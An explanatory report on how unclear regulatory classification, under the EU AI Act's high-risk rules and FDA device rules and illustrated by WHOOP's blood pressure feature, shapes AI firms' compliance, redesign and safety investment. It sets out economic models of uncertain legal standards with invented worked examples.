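# How uncertainty about regulatory classification shapes AI firms' safety investment and product design

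## What classification decides, and how firms can respond when it is unclear

Regulatory classification is the legal decision about which category a product, model or company belongs to, and so which duties apply. Much of the law on artificial intelligence works through such categories. The European Union's AI Act reserves its longest list of duties for "high-risk" systems, American law requires sellers of medical devices to go through a regulator before selling them, and newer statutes single out "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Firms often do not know which category they fall into, because legislators wrote the definition in general terms and no court has yet applied it to a similar product. How a firm responds to that uncertainty affects what it builds and how much it spends on preventing harm.

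### One product, two possible categories

WHOOP, a Boston company, sells a screenless fitness band. In 2025 it began offering Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that uses a trained model to estimate the wearer's blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. The wearer first calibrates the feature once with an ordinary cuff. WHOOP says it developed the model using more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members, then checked the results against clinical readings.

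If the feature is a wellness product, WHOOP can sell it without seeking permission first. American law excludes software from the definition of a medical device if its maker intends it to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it has no relation to diagnosing or treating disease. If the feature is a medical device, WHOOP must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it and submit evidence for clearance or approval. Selling it without doing so can lead to seizure, an injunction or civil fines.

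The FDA took the second view in its *Warning Letter* (2025) of 14 July, arguing that a blood pressure figure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the label says. In the FDA's view, WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh the design, which showed the reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge. The agency also had evidence of people using the feature to monitor their hypertension. WHOOP disagreed and said in August that it would not disable the tool, as Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported.

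The FDA then changed its position, issuing new guidance on wellness products in January 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the agency will generally leave alone a noninvasive product that estimates blood pressure if, among other conditions, the output is only for wellness, poses no safety risk and does not stand in for an authorised device. In June the FDA told WHOOP in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified".

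### What exactly is in doubt

Classification uncertainty is doubt about whether a product falls in a category. A firm that knows how its product is classified may still not know what its duties require or when they start. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes developers and auditors struggling to turn the AI Act's abstract requirements into testable properties. The EU has also postponed its high-risk rules, from August 2026 to December 2027 for some and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others, and the guidance on which systems those rules cover came out in May 2026 after an initial February deadline, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

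A firm may also not know whether anyone will enforce the rules, and the FDA removed only this doubt for WHOOP. Under its wellness policy, the agency does not examine whether a low-risk product is a device. The closeout letter therefore settles the enforcement question for one version of one feature, but leaves its legal classification unresolved between WHOOP and the agency.

Uncertainty about whether a law covers a firm needs a different remedy from uncertainty about how to comply. A technical standard helps a firm that knows the law covers it, as does a safe harbour, a rule that treats a firm as compliant if it takes specified steps. Neither helps a firm determine whether the law covers it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address only whether a system is high-risk, and the Commission plans separate guidance on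 the requirements.

Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In the meantime, the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) makes the first assessment, and national authorities supervise. According to *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), many definitions, including the definition of high risk, will become clearer only through practice and case law.

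A firm that judges for itself how the law applies to it can over-comply, doing more than the law turns out to require, or under-comply, doing less. When it decides, it may have no way to tell which mistake it is making.

### Where laws draw the line

Duties begin at the category boundary. Legislators have mostly used four kinds of boundary, and each leaves room for doubt in a different way.

Many laws classify a product by its **intended purpose**, the use its maker declares. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) states that the high-risk status of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, depends on the field of application and not on the architecture. The same agent could be high-risk when it ranks job applicants and not when it books travel. It remains unclear how much the maker's own words count. The FDA considers a product's design and the circumstances of its sale as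 well as its label. The European Commission takes a similar approach in its draft. A clause excluding high-risk uses will not help a provider whose examples and marketing promote them, and a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its documents do not consistently exclude such uses.

Other boundaries depend on the **degree of human involvement**. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) look for ways a firm could comply with the letter of the AI Act while defeating its aim. They note that the Act's definition of an AI system requires some autonomy, so a tool whose advice a person is free to ignore might arguably fall outside it. But people tend to over-rely on machine advice, and a reviewer who approves everything changes the legal position with very little practical effect. Human involvement can also affect how demanding a firm's duties are within a category.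 A 2026 FDA discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI proposes ranking them by how independently they act and how much a wrong output would matter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the outline of this approach.

Classification can remain uncertain even when the law sets a numerical threshold. The AI Act places a general-purpose model in its "systemic risk" class when its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25. Yew and colleagues point out that this total is very hard to measure when training is spread across many separate machines. A developer can also use a model above the threshold to train a smaller one below it that performs nearly as well, so even a clear classification can be only loosely related to risk.

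The last kind is **release status**, which is whether a firm has put a product on the market, published it openly or kept it for research or its own use. The AI Act exempts systems that a firm develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, and applies lighter rules to many open-source releases. Yew and colleagues observe that the research exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research. In AI companies the same team may do research and build products, so work can move from one status to the other without anyone making that decision.

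### Five responses

A firm that is unsure whether a regulation covers its product can **comply as if covered**. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs, while the Act's highest fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A large company with a product near the line may find compliance cheap compared with the risk of a fine, but a start-up may have to spend most of a year's budget on it. Complying increases safety investment if the duties include tests the firm would otherwise have skipped, but it can reduce that investment if the engineers who would have run the tests are writing documentation instead.

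A firm can **wait** for a regulator or a court to clarify the classification. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite studies and surveys that link legal uncertainty to hesitant investment, but the effect on safety depends on what the firm delays. Delaying a launch keeps an unproven product away from users and gives the firm time for testing. If the firm is already selling the product and delays only the safety work until it knows whether the law requires it, users are left exposed in the meantime.

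The third course is to **redesign to avoid the category**, changing a product's features, labels or structure so that it falls outside. This may well make people safer if the firm removes the hazardous function, but relabelling alone leaves the hazard in place. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes a hypothetical case between these two, in which firms split a high-risk decision system into pre-filters, recommendation models and human checks that each fall below the regulatory threshold on their own. The danger is that nobody then has a duty to test the whole system.

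A firm that redesigns a model to stay out of a stricter class may even want to avoid safety evidence. If strong results on capability tests help put a model in that class, its developer has a reason to pick tests on which the model does poorly. Yew and colleagues call this tactic benchmark shopping.

A firm can also **withdraw** a product from a use, a group of users or a country where its classification is unclear. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, found "regulatory flight" and a lack of regulatory guidance among the reasons earlier writers give for AI projects not going ahead. Withdrawal ends the risk from that product in that place, but it usually ends the safety work on it too, and some users will turn to a supplier who takes less care.

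A firm can also **ignore the question** of how its product is classified. Australia's medical regulator evaluated 12 AI scribes, programs that turn a doctor's consultation into notes, and found that eight contained functions meeting the definition of a medical device. No supplier had registered its product as one, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*. If a firm never checks its product's category, the law doesn't prompt it to do safety work, though its customers or engineers may.

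WHOOP's conduct in 2025 does not fit neatly into one of these categories. It kept selling its product, but it had met with the FDA twice and set out its legal argument in a letter, so it was contesting the classification rather than ignoring it. It later changed the product as well. Firms combine these responses and switch between them as the likely outcomes change.

### Safety investment and compliance spending

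Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that a firm spends on finding and reducing harm, whether or not a law requires it. Compliance spending goes toward meeting and documenting legal duties, and may or may not reduce harm. Some spending is both. WHOOP's comparison of its estimates with clinical readings, if it went as the company describes, was only safety investment because it was not part of an FDA application. In an application, the same study would have been both, and the related fees and paperwork would have been only compliance spending.

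*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) similarly sorts the AI Act's high-risk requirements into those concerning risks of AI, process, and documentation. A firm could spend heavily on process and documentation while barely changing its work on the risks themselves, and its compliance budget would look the same as that of a firm that did the reverse.

Neither kind of spending shows whether anyone became safer. The FDA warned that a falsely low reading from WHOOP's feature could reassure a person with hypertension and delay treatment, which could lead to stroke or heart failure. Yet the warning letter reports no test of the feature's accuracy, as WHOOP pointed out. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, a law firm publication, adds that falling under the 2026 wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.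 In two letters eleven months apart, the agency decided how it would treat the feature but made no finding on whether its readings are accurate.

### Tracing a choice to the uncertainty

Firms can easily cite legal uncertainty as a reason for their decisions. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of annual reports to the American securities regulator, found that legal risks, including regulatory uncertainty, were the most widely disclosed AI risks. A reason that so many firms cite explains little about any single decision. A company that drops a product because the product loses money may also prefer to blame the law, since that is less embarrassing and may help its lobbying.

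Chappidi and Singh's findings allow a rough check on the reasons organisations give publicly for abandoning AI systems. They examined 91 publicly documented cases, and legal or regulatory concerns played a part in about four in ten. They also asked practitioners, anonymously, about projects that their organisations had dropped or, in the respondent's view, should have dropped. Of those 17 cases, legal concerns figured in one and development difficulties in 14. The gap is a reason not to treat the public record as a fair sample of motives, though it does not prove that the public reasons were false. The public cases came from a database of incidents, mostly involving systems already in use, whereas many of the practitioners' projects ended before release, and 17 is a very small number. Public explanations can also give a practical reason and leave out other concerns. When Stanford took down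 its language model Alpaca, which critics had faulted for misinformation, its spokesperson publicly cited only the cost of upkeep.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a firm planned its classification when it did not. A developer may train a small model because small models are cheap to run, and fall below the 10^25 threshold by accident. A software company may keep a doctor in the process because doctors insist on it. Yew and colleagues concede that there is little documentation so far of firms gaming the AI Act, and they often rely on precedents from other areas of law. Yesil writes that the scribe suppliers used disclaimers to bypass oversight. Perhaps they did, but the count of unregistered products could be the same if suppliers had added a feature without noticing that it changed the product's category.

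Three questions therefore apply to every case: what was unclear, what changed in the product or the safety work, and what evidence shows that the uncertainty caused the change.

WHOOP's classification depended on a fairly specific question: whether a blood pressure estimate is diagnostic by nature, or only when the seller makes medical claims for it. *WHOOP, There It Is* (Karow, 2026), a medical-technology consultant's account from January, found that the company had apparently changed little in its interface or marketing beyond dropping claims of "medical" or "clinical" grade. In June the FDA credited the company with changes to both product and labelling but did not list them. Neither source mentions any new safety testing.

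The third question is much harder to answer. The FDA wrote that WHOOP made its changes in response to the warning letter, which is good evidence that the letter caused them. But in that letter the FDA stated flatly that the feature was a device, which is close to the opposite of uncertainty. Doubt about the category might better explain WHOOP's earlier decisions to launch without clearance and then to refuse to pull the feature. Money might also explain them, since Karow notes that WHOOP bundled the feature into its highest subscription tier. Under the same statute, Aktiia and Apple obtained FDA clearance in 2025 for a blood pressure monitor and a hypertension alert, respectively. This shows that another route was open, though both companies were making medical claims and their products' category was in far less doubt.

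## What economic models predict when the legal line is uncertain

A firm that is unsure where a legal line lies may take more care than the law requires, or less. Economists have identified some of the conditions that lead to each outcome, and some that make it more profitable to wait, redesign or withdraw. Their models can show which facts about a firm would make it profitable to launch a feature without clearance, as WHOOP did, and so what to look for in a real case. They cannot establish WHOOP's actual reasons.

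### Two pulls in opposite directions

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) models a firm facing a vague rule, and much of the later work builds on that model. Its example is a railway whose sparks may set fire to the fields beside the track. The railway takes more risk if it runs more trains or spends less on spark arresters.

A firm takes on a level of risk, x. Its gain, B(x), rises with x, but each extra unit of risk adds less than the one before. The expected harm to other people, L(x), also rises, and each extra unit adds more than the one before. The best level for society, x*, is where a little more risk would add as much harm as gain, so B′(x*) = L′(x*), where the prime marks how fast a quantity rises with x.

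A court later decides how much risk the law allowed. A firm that stayed within the limit pays nothing, and a firm that exceeded it pays for the whole harm, L(x). If the limit were x* and the firm knew it, the firm would choose exactly x*. Calfee and Craswell suppose instead that the firm must act before it learns the limit, knowing only how likely each possible limit is. Let F(x) be the probability that the limit turns out to lie below x, which is also the probability that the firm has to pay. Its expected profit is

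P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x)

and a small increase in risk changes that profit at the rate

P′(x) = B′(x) − F(x)L′(x) − F′(x)L(x).

Would the firm stay at the social optimum? At x*, L′(x*) can stand in for B′(x*), which gives

P′(x*) = (1 − F(x*))L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*).

If this is positive, the firm gains by taking more risk than x* and so under-complies; if it is negative, the firm gains by taking less and so over-complies.

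The quantity (1 − F(x*))L′(x*) is an incentive to take more risk. A little more risk does L′(x*) of extra harm, but with probability 1 − F(x*) the firm turns out to be within the limit and other people bear that harm. A low chance of punishment weakens a penalty for the same reason.

The quantity F′(x*)L(x*) gives the firm a reason to be more cautious. F′(x*) measures how quickly the chance of liability rises as the firm takes more risk. Taking slightly less risk makes the firm slightly less likely to be held liable, and if it avoids liability, it avoids paying all of L(x*).

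This second incentive exists only because the penalty jumps at the limit. If a firm that exceeds a limit z instead pays only for the extra harm, L(x) − L(z), then a firm just over the limit owes almost nothing and gains little by moving back under it. The term F′(x*)L(x*) drops out, leaving P′(x*) = (1 − F(x*))L′(x*), which is never negative. Uncertainty can then produce under-compliance but not over-compliance.

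Calfee and Craswell analyzed uncertainty about a firm's duties, specifically how much care a law demands. Their reasoning also applies to uncertainty about whether a product falls inside a legal category, if the firm can gradually move the product toward or away from the boundary, for instance by changing how much a tool does without a person or how medical its claims sound. F(x) is then the chance that the product falls inside the category, and the penalty is what the firm pays for selling it without meeting the category's duties.

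### How the width of the doubt changes the answer

An invented example illustrates the two pulls. Let B(x) = 20x − x²/2 and L(x) = x²/2. Then B′(x) = 20 − x and L′(x) = x, which are equal at x* = 10. Let the legal limit be equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 − w and 10 + w. A larger w means more uncertainty, and the court is as likely to be too strict as too lenient.

At x = 10, the chance of liability is one half and rises with risk at a rate of 1/(2w). Total harm is 50 and rises with risk at a rate of 10. The formula then gives P′(10) = 5 − 25/w, which is negative when w is below 5, zero when w is 5, and positive when w is above 5.

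The firm's actual choice is the x at which P′(x) is zero. With w = 2.5, the chance of liability is (x − 7.5)/5, and the condition becomes 20 + 0.5x − 0.3x² = 0, which gives x of about 9.0. The same method gives the other rows.

| Width of doubt, w | Possible limits | Risk chosen if the firm pays for the whole harm | Risk chosen if it pays only for the extra harm | Expected profit when paying for the whole harm |
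|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 150 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 to 12.5 | 9.0 | 11.3 | 127 |
| 5 | 5 to 15 | 10 | 11.9 | 125 |
| 10 | 0 to 20 | 11.0 | 12.4 | 126 |

Mild uncertainty about the legal line leads firms to over-comply, while wide uncertainty leads them to under-comply. When w, the measure of uncertainty, is 2.5, cutting back from 10 to 9 lowers the chance of liability from 50% to 30%, which is worth the lost business. When w is 10, the same cutback lowers it only to 45%.

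The penalty that would correct the firm's choice also depends on how wide the uncertainty is. A common rule of thumb is to divide the penalty by the chance of punishment, which here would mean doubling it. Calfee and Craswell show that this rule works if firms pay only for the extra harm. If they pay for the whole harm, the right multiplier in this example is two thirds when w is 2.5, one when w is 5, and four thirds when w is 10. A legislature that doubled fines to compensate for a mildly unclear category would make over-compliance worse.

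In these models, risk-averse firms lean further toward over-compliance because they will pay extra to avoid risk. Under-compliance is most likely when the socially best level of risk is close to zero. Expected harm at that level is small, so a firm near it can reduce its liability only slightly by taking more care. This is worrying for technologies whose worst failures people want to make very rare.

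### Choosing among the five responses

Often a firm must make a yes-or-no decision about whether to treat its product as covered, rather than adjust by degrees. The five responses are then separate alternatives, each with its own cost.

Suppose a hypothetical company would pay €300,000 to comply, which is within the range of the European estimates. The company puts the chance that the law covers its product at 0.4. If the law does cover it and the company has not complied, the regulator has a 0.25 chance of catching it, and the penalty is €4 million. Doing nothing therefore has an expected cost of 0.4 × 0.25 × €4 million = €400,000.

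Redesigning the product costs 150 and cuts the chance that the law covers it to 0.1. The expected penalty is then 0.1 × 0.25 × 4,000 = 100, for an expected total of 250. The company can instead delay the launch until the authorities classify the product. The delay costs 80 in lost sales, and the company then pays for compliance only if the law requires it, for an expected total of 80 + 0.4 × 300 = 200.

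| Response | Original figures | Delay costs 200 | Delay costs 200 and redesign costs 220 | Original costs, chance of catching 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 300 | 300 | **300** | 300 |
| Ignore | 400 | 400 | 400 | **160** |
| Redesign | 250 | **250** | 320 | 190 |
| Wait | **200** | 320 | 320 | 200 |

Waiting is cheapest on the original figures. If a rival is about to launch and delay costs 200 instead of 80, redesign becomes cheapest. If the redesign is also harder than the company expected and costs 220, compliance becomes cheapest. With the original costs but a regulator that catches only one offender in ten, ignoring the question is cheapest. The company withdraws the product if its expected profit, before any of these costs, is less than the lowest figure in the relevant column, so on the original figures it would not launch a product expected to earn 150.

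The law is equally unclear in all four columns. The company's behaviour changes with the cost of delay, the cost of engineering and the strength of enforcement. The cheapest option is never more than 50 cheaper than the next, so two honest firms with slightly different legal advice could easily choose differently. A firm's choice is therefore weak evidence of how uncertain it was about the law.

The ranking also does not depend on safety. The company pays 300 for compliance even if that produces only paperwork instead of useful tests, and 150 for a redesign even if it removes a label and not a hazard.

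### The value of waiting

With the original figures, the company does better to wait because it cannot recover what it spends on compliance. If it complies today, it spends 300. If it waits for an answer, it spends 300 only with probability 0.4, which saves 180 on average, so waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than 180. If the company could recover the full 300 on learning that the law did not cover its product, complying at once would cost only 120 on average, and waiting would have no advantage. Economists call the saving of 180 the option value of waiting, and the idea applies to any investment that a firm cannot undo and might regret.

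Waiting is most valuable when the company is truly unsure whether the law covers its product. If redesign is not an option and the other original figures stay the same, the company does best to ignore the question when it puts the chance of coverage below about 0.11, and to comply when it puts that chance above about 0.73. Between those figures it does best to wait, which fits the surveys that link legal uncertainty to hesitant investment.

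Uncertainty about classification gives a firm a good reason to postpone compliance spending but a much weaker reason to postpone safety investment. A conformity file is close to worthless if its category turns out not to apply, whereas tests that find dangerous errors keep most of their value however the product is classified. If managers hold one budget for both, they may postpone both anyway.

Waiting is also worthwhile only if an answer is likely to come. If the company would redesign at a cost of 250 after waiting and hearing nothing, waiting is better than redesigning at once only when the chance of an answer is above about 62%. The European Commission's guidance on high-risk systems doesn't bind courts, so it may resolve less of the uncertainty than a waiting firm hopes.

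The firm that gets a legal question settled may not be the one that benefits most. Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, notes that a firm testing the limits bears the possible penalties alone, while every other firm learns from the court's decision. Each company would therefore prefer that a rival go to court first, so a category may stay unclear for longer than the industry as a whole would like.

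### Redesign as regulatory arbitrage

Lawyers use the term "regulatory arbitrage" for redesigning something mainly to change its legal treatment. The parties exploit a gap between the economics of a deal and the way the law treats it, according to the legal scholar Victor Fleischer's abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010). *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) recounts Fleischer's example of a company that would be better governed if it incorporated in Delaware but chooses Bermuda for the tax saving. Such planning is rational as long as the saving exceeds the cost of the restructuring.

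Pollman separates arbitrage between countries from arbitrage between legal categories. Facebook used the first kind when it moved responsibility for 1.5 billion users' data from Ireland to its American headquarters before Europe's stricter privacy law took effect. Pandora, an internet radio company, tried the second. It bought a conventional radio station so that it would count as a mixed business and pay lower royalties for much the same music.

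In the invented example, redesign is a form of arbitrage that costs 150 and cuts the expected penalty by 300, assuming the regulator accepts the new design. But a company that changes only its wording may not persuade the regulator, just as WHOOP's disclaimers did not persuade the FDA in 2025. In that case, if the regulator looks at what the product does, the chance that the law covers the product stays at 0.4, and the total cost is 150 + 400 = 550, the worst outcome so far. Uncertainty about how far a regulator will look past labels therefore discourages cosmetic redesign more than real redesign.

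Fleischer identifies legal, professional, ethical and political constraints on regulatory arbitrage, along with transaction costs, according to *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). Pollman adds that a company may lose public goodwill if people notice the harm to society. A company also cannot always choose a single law in isolation, because a country's rules come with its investors, workers and other laws.

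Some firms try to change the law, whereas firms engaged in regulatory arbitrage take it as given. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies, including Uber, Airbnb and Tesla, for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. These companies may operate in a legal grey area, grow "too big to ban" and call on their users for political support.

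Such a firm can partly influence the probabilities in the example. If rapid growth cut the regulator's chance of penalising it from 0.25 to 0.125, ignoring the question would cost 200, the same as waiting. Any further drop in that chance, or any future change in the law that its users helped to win, would then favour launching. The legal grey area is part of what attracts the firm, because a clear prohibition would be harder to overcome through growth.

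### When it pays not to know

So far the company has gained from information. If it could pay 20 for a reliable ruling on its category, its expected cost would be 20 + 0.4 × 300 = 140, less than any figure in the table. In other circumstances, a firm might prefer not to know its category.

A firm can save money by not testing its product if the law requires it to repair only the faults it knows about and doesn't penalize it for failing to look. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that a product has a serious fault, a test that would find the fault costs 20, and repairing it costs 300. Testing the product and repairing any fault found would cost the firm 140 on average. If the fault would do 2,000 of harm to users, testing and repair would prevent 800 of expected harm, but the firm has no financial reason to test.

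The incentive reverses if the firm must pay for harm whether it knew or not. Even if injured users succeeded in only a quarter of cases, not testing would cost 0.4 × 0.25 × 2,000 = 200, and the firm would test. Lang, reviewing the literature, reports that Kaplow and Shavell found that private incentives to gather information were often excessive under the liability rules they studied. Economics therefore gives reason to expect firms to avoid finding things out where ignorance is a defence, but not in general.

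Categories can create such a defence when test results help decide a product's class. A firm can then go beyond benchmark shopping and not run the test at all. Firms have much less incentive to do this if the boundary depends on something they record anyway, such as training compute. Requiring tests on both sides of the line would remove most of the incentive.

### When uncertainty helps

Lawyers usually treat legal certainty as a good in itself. Several economists have found conditions under which some doubt does better.

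*Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) models firms that face different costs of care, while a simple rule holds them all to the same standard. When firms know where the legal line is, most take just enough care to reach it. Even a firm that could cheaply do more stops there, because extra care earns it nothing. When the line is uncertain, each extra bit of care lowers the chance of liability a little, so firms with low costs of care take more and those with high costs take less.

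The benefit of legal uncertainty depends on how much there is. In Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's numerical example, a little doubt raises the combined cost of accidents and precautions, because firms overshoot the expected standard. More doubt brings the total down almost to the theoretical minimum. Still more weakens everyone's incentives until the total is higher than under a perfectly clear rule. They suggest that uncertainty may also smooth the effects of thresholds that classify an activity for regulation or tax. A blurred boundary would give a developer less reason to stop just short of it, but developers well below the boundary would lose the assurance that they owe nothing.

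Lang looks at firms deciding whether to do something at all. His example is a European competition rule that exempts certain contracts if the companies' market shares are below 30%, but nobody can be sure how the authority will measure the share. Suppose its estimate may be off by up to ten points either way, with every error equally likely, and the penalty is 600. A firm with a 25% share has a one in four chance of a penalty, an expected cost of 150. A firm with a 35% share has a three in four chance, an expected cost of 450. If the contract is worth 100 to the smaller firm and 500 to the larger one, only the larger goes ahead, whereas with perfect measurement only the smaller would.

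In Lang's model, moderate doubt screens out marginal projects near the line and lets valuable ones through. In his numerical examples, the best amount of doubt raises welfare by 30% to 305% over a clear rule. He cautions that too much doubt destroys the benefit, that unclear rules may lead firms to waste money on defensive evidence, and that an authority with vague rules is harder to hold to account. He does not recommend writing ambiguous laws on purpose.

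The screen favours firms with large private gains, which helps society only if those gains do not come from causing more harm. In his model, a firm's gain is unrelated to the harm it does once the authority's measure is fixed. But some AI developers may gain the most because they skip costly precautions, and among them the screen would select the wrong projects.

Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, ask how legal uncertainty affects firms' own profits. Their running example is a small livestock operation, which American water law puts in a regulated category if it is a "significant contributor of pollutants". The farm must decide how much of its waste to capture without knowing what "significant" means.

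Suppose the farm captures half its waste and the regulator is more likely to pursue larger violations, with the chance of enforcement equal to the gap between the required share and the share captured. If the regulator requires exactly 50%, the chance of enforcement is zero. If it is equally likely to require 30% or 70%, the chance is 0.1, and if it is equally likely to require 10% or 90%, the chance is 0.2. The average requirement is 50% in all three cases, but the farm is worse off as the range widens because it gets no reward for exceeding a lenient standard and faces more risk under a strict one. The result is the same if fines grow with the size of the violation.

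The result reverses if the farm needs permission first and the regulator approves only proposals that clear the standard comfortably. If the chance of approval equals the margin by which the farm exceeds the requirement, it is zero when the regulator requires exactly half, 0.1 with the narrower spread and 0.2 with the wider one. Under a very strict reading the farm is only refused, while under a very lenient one it can be approved. A firm may therefore have good reason to lobby for clear rules where regulators punish afterwards and to accept vague ones where they approve in advance. However, the extra approvals benefit society only if the products do.

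By contrast, uncertainty about the size of the fine or the chance of an inspection doesn't change the firm's profit as long as the averages stay the same. Baker and Raskolnikov also explain why the plain case in the table above shows no consistent pattern. As uncertainty about the legal line grows, expected profit falls from 150 to 127 and then 125, before rising to 126. Without graduated fines or targeted enforcement, more uncertainty about the line may raise or lower the firm's profit.

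*Probabilistic Compliance* (Raskolnikov, 2017) offers an alternative to the standard theory of deterrence. In its framework, less legal uncertainty tends to lead to more compliant positions and larger private gains. The market for legal advice tends to erode compliance over time, but a regulator can counter this by clarifying the law or by repeating that it is still unclear.

### An AI model in which everyone knows the rules

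*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build on it, such as travel agencies with a customer chatbot. The supplier decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm can add its own safety training before competing for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, and more safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

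Each firm has a target level of safety based on its own accident costs. If the safety the supplier provides falls short of that target, the firm makes up the difference. Otherwise it adds nothing. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each gains at the others' expense. The supplier may invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the value its safety work creates.

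A legal minimum below the firms' target has no effect in this model. A minimum above it raises safety investment, but if it is too strict, the firms may stop using the supplier's model or the supplier may leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that work and fines large enough to ensure compliance. He considers rules on the firms and rules on the supplier separately, and in each case everyone knows who must comply.

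Adding doubt about the category would change the result. Suppose the extra training needed to reach the minimum costs a firm 300, and the other figures from the invented example stay the same. If the regulator catches one offender in four, the expected penalty for falling short is 400, so the firm meets the minimum. If it catches one in ten, the expected penalty is 160, and the firm falls back to its own target. Even a firm that ignores the law does some safety work, because accidents still cost it money. The amount depends on its customers and competitors, which is one reason failing to comply with a statute does not show that a firm has neglected safety.

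Tsoy also finds that larger fines for accidents raise total safety investment. Such fines do not require anyone to classify the product beforehand. In a related result, Calfee and Craswell conclude that if a firm always paid for the harm it caused, whichever side of the line it was on, F would equal one, both distortions would disappear, and the firm would choose x*.

### Assumptions that fit AI badly

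Calfee and Craswell's model uses a single variable for both how dangerous a firm's conduct is and how close it comes to the legal line. This fits a railway, which starts fewer fires when it takes more precautions than the law requires. For an AI product, danger and closeness to the legal line can vary independently, so a developer that stays far from a category boundary may be no safer than one that crosses it.

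The models also assume that the firm can estimate the odds sensibly. A railway could consult a long record of fires and lawsuits, but a company selling a new kind of chatbot may have no similar case to learn from. The 0.4 in the worked example would then be little more than a lawyer's guess, and a different guess could reverse the decision. Managers who distrust every estimate may copy their competitors instead, and none of these models describes that behavior.

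Most of the models assume that the firm decides once and that neither its product nor the law changes. But AI developers update their products after release, and a new function can immediately put a product in a different legal category. Legislators also change the law, as the EU did when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. A company that pays to find out how its product is classified may therefore get an answer about a version it no longer sells.

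Calfee and Craswell's model also fits the AI Act's penalties poorly, because it starts with damages that match the harm, whereas the Act caps its fines however large the harm. A fixed fine may persuade a firm to stay within the legal line, but it gives a firm that expects to be over the line no reason to limit the harm further.

The mismatch is greatest for the largest harms. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that more training data can reduce. A firm worth €5 million with a 1% chance of causing €10 billion of damage creates an expected harm of €100 million, but the most it can expect to pay is €50,000. A ruling on its legal category would close that gap only if the category imposed duties that apply before the damage occurs.

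## The European Union's high-risk category

A provider of a high-risk system must meet the AI Act's duties by the time it puts the system on the EU market, before any harm occurs. These duties address problems such as bias, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack. Article 6 sets out how a provider decides whether its system is high-risk.

### How Article 6 sorts systems

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Annex I of the Act lists about 20 EU product laws, including the one on medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product before sale.

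A system can also be high-risk because of its intended use. Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. It covers only the particular uses it lists within each area. In employment, for example, it covers software that filters job applications, but generally not software that answers a new employee's questions about company policy.

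Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list of high-risk uses, because the reviewer does not change what the system is for. A CV-ranking tool, for example, stays on the list even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

Article 6(3) then lets some of the listed systems out again. A provider can claim an exemption if its system's intended task is one of the following:

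- a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned documents into text or spotting duplicates;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in it;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing files or looking up the relevant legal provisions.

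A system that meets any one of the four conditions can leave the high-risk category even if some risk remains, because the Act has no separate test of whether the system is dangerous.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemptions. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but using those facts to predict or judge something about them is. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for recruitment decisions that depart from company policy. The tool could qualify for an exemption unless it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

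A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasoning before it sells the system. It must describe the system's purpose, explain why the system is on the Annex III list, name the exemption and show that the system does not profile people. It must also register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the duties for high-risk systems.

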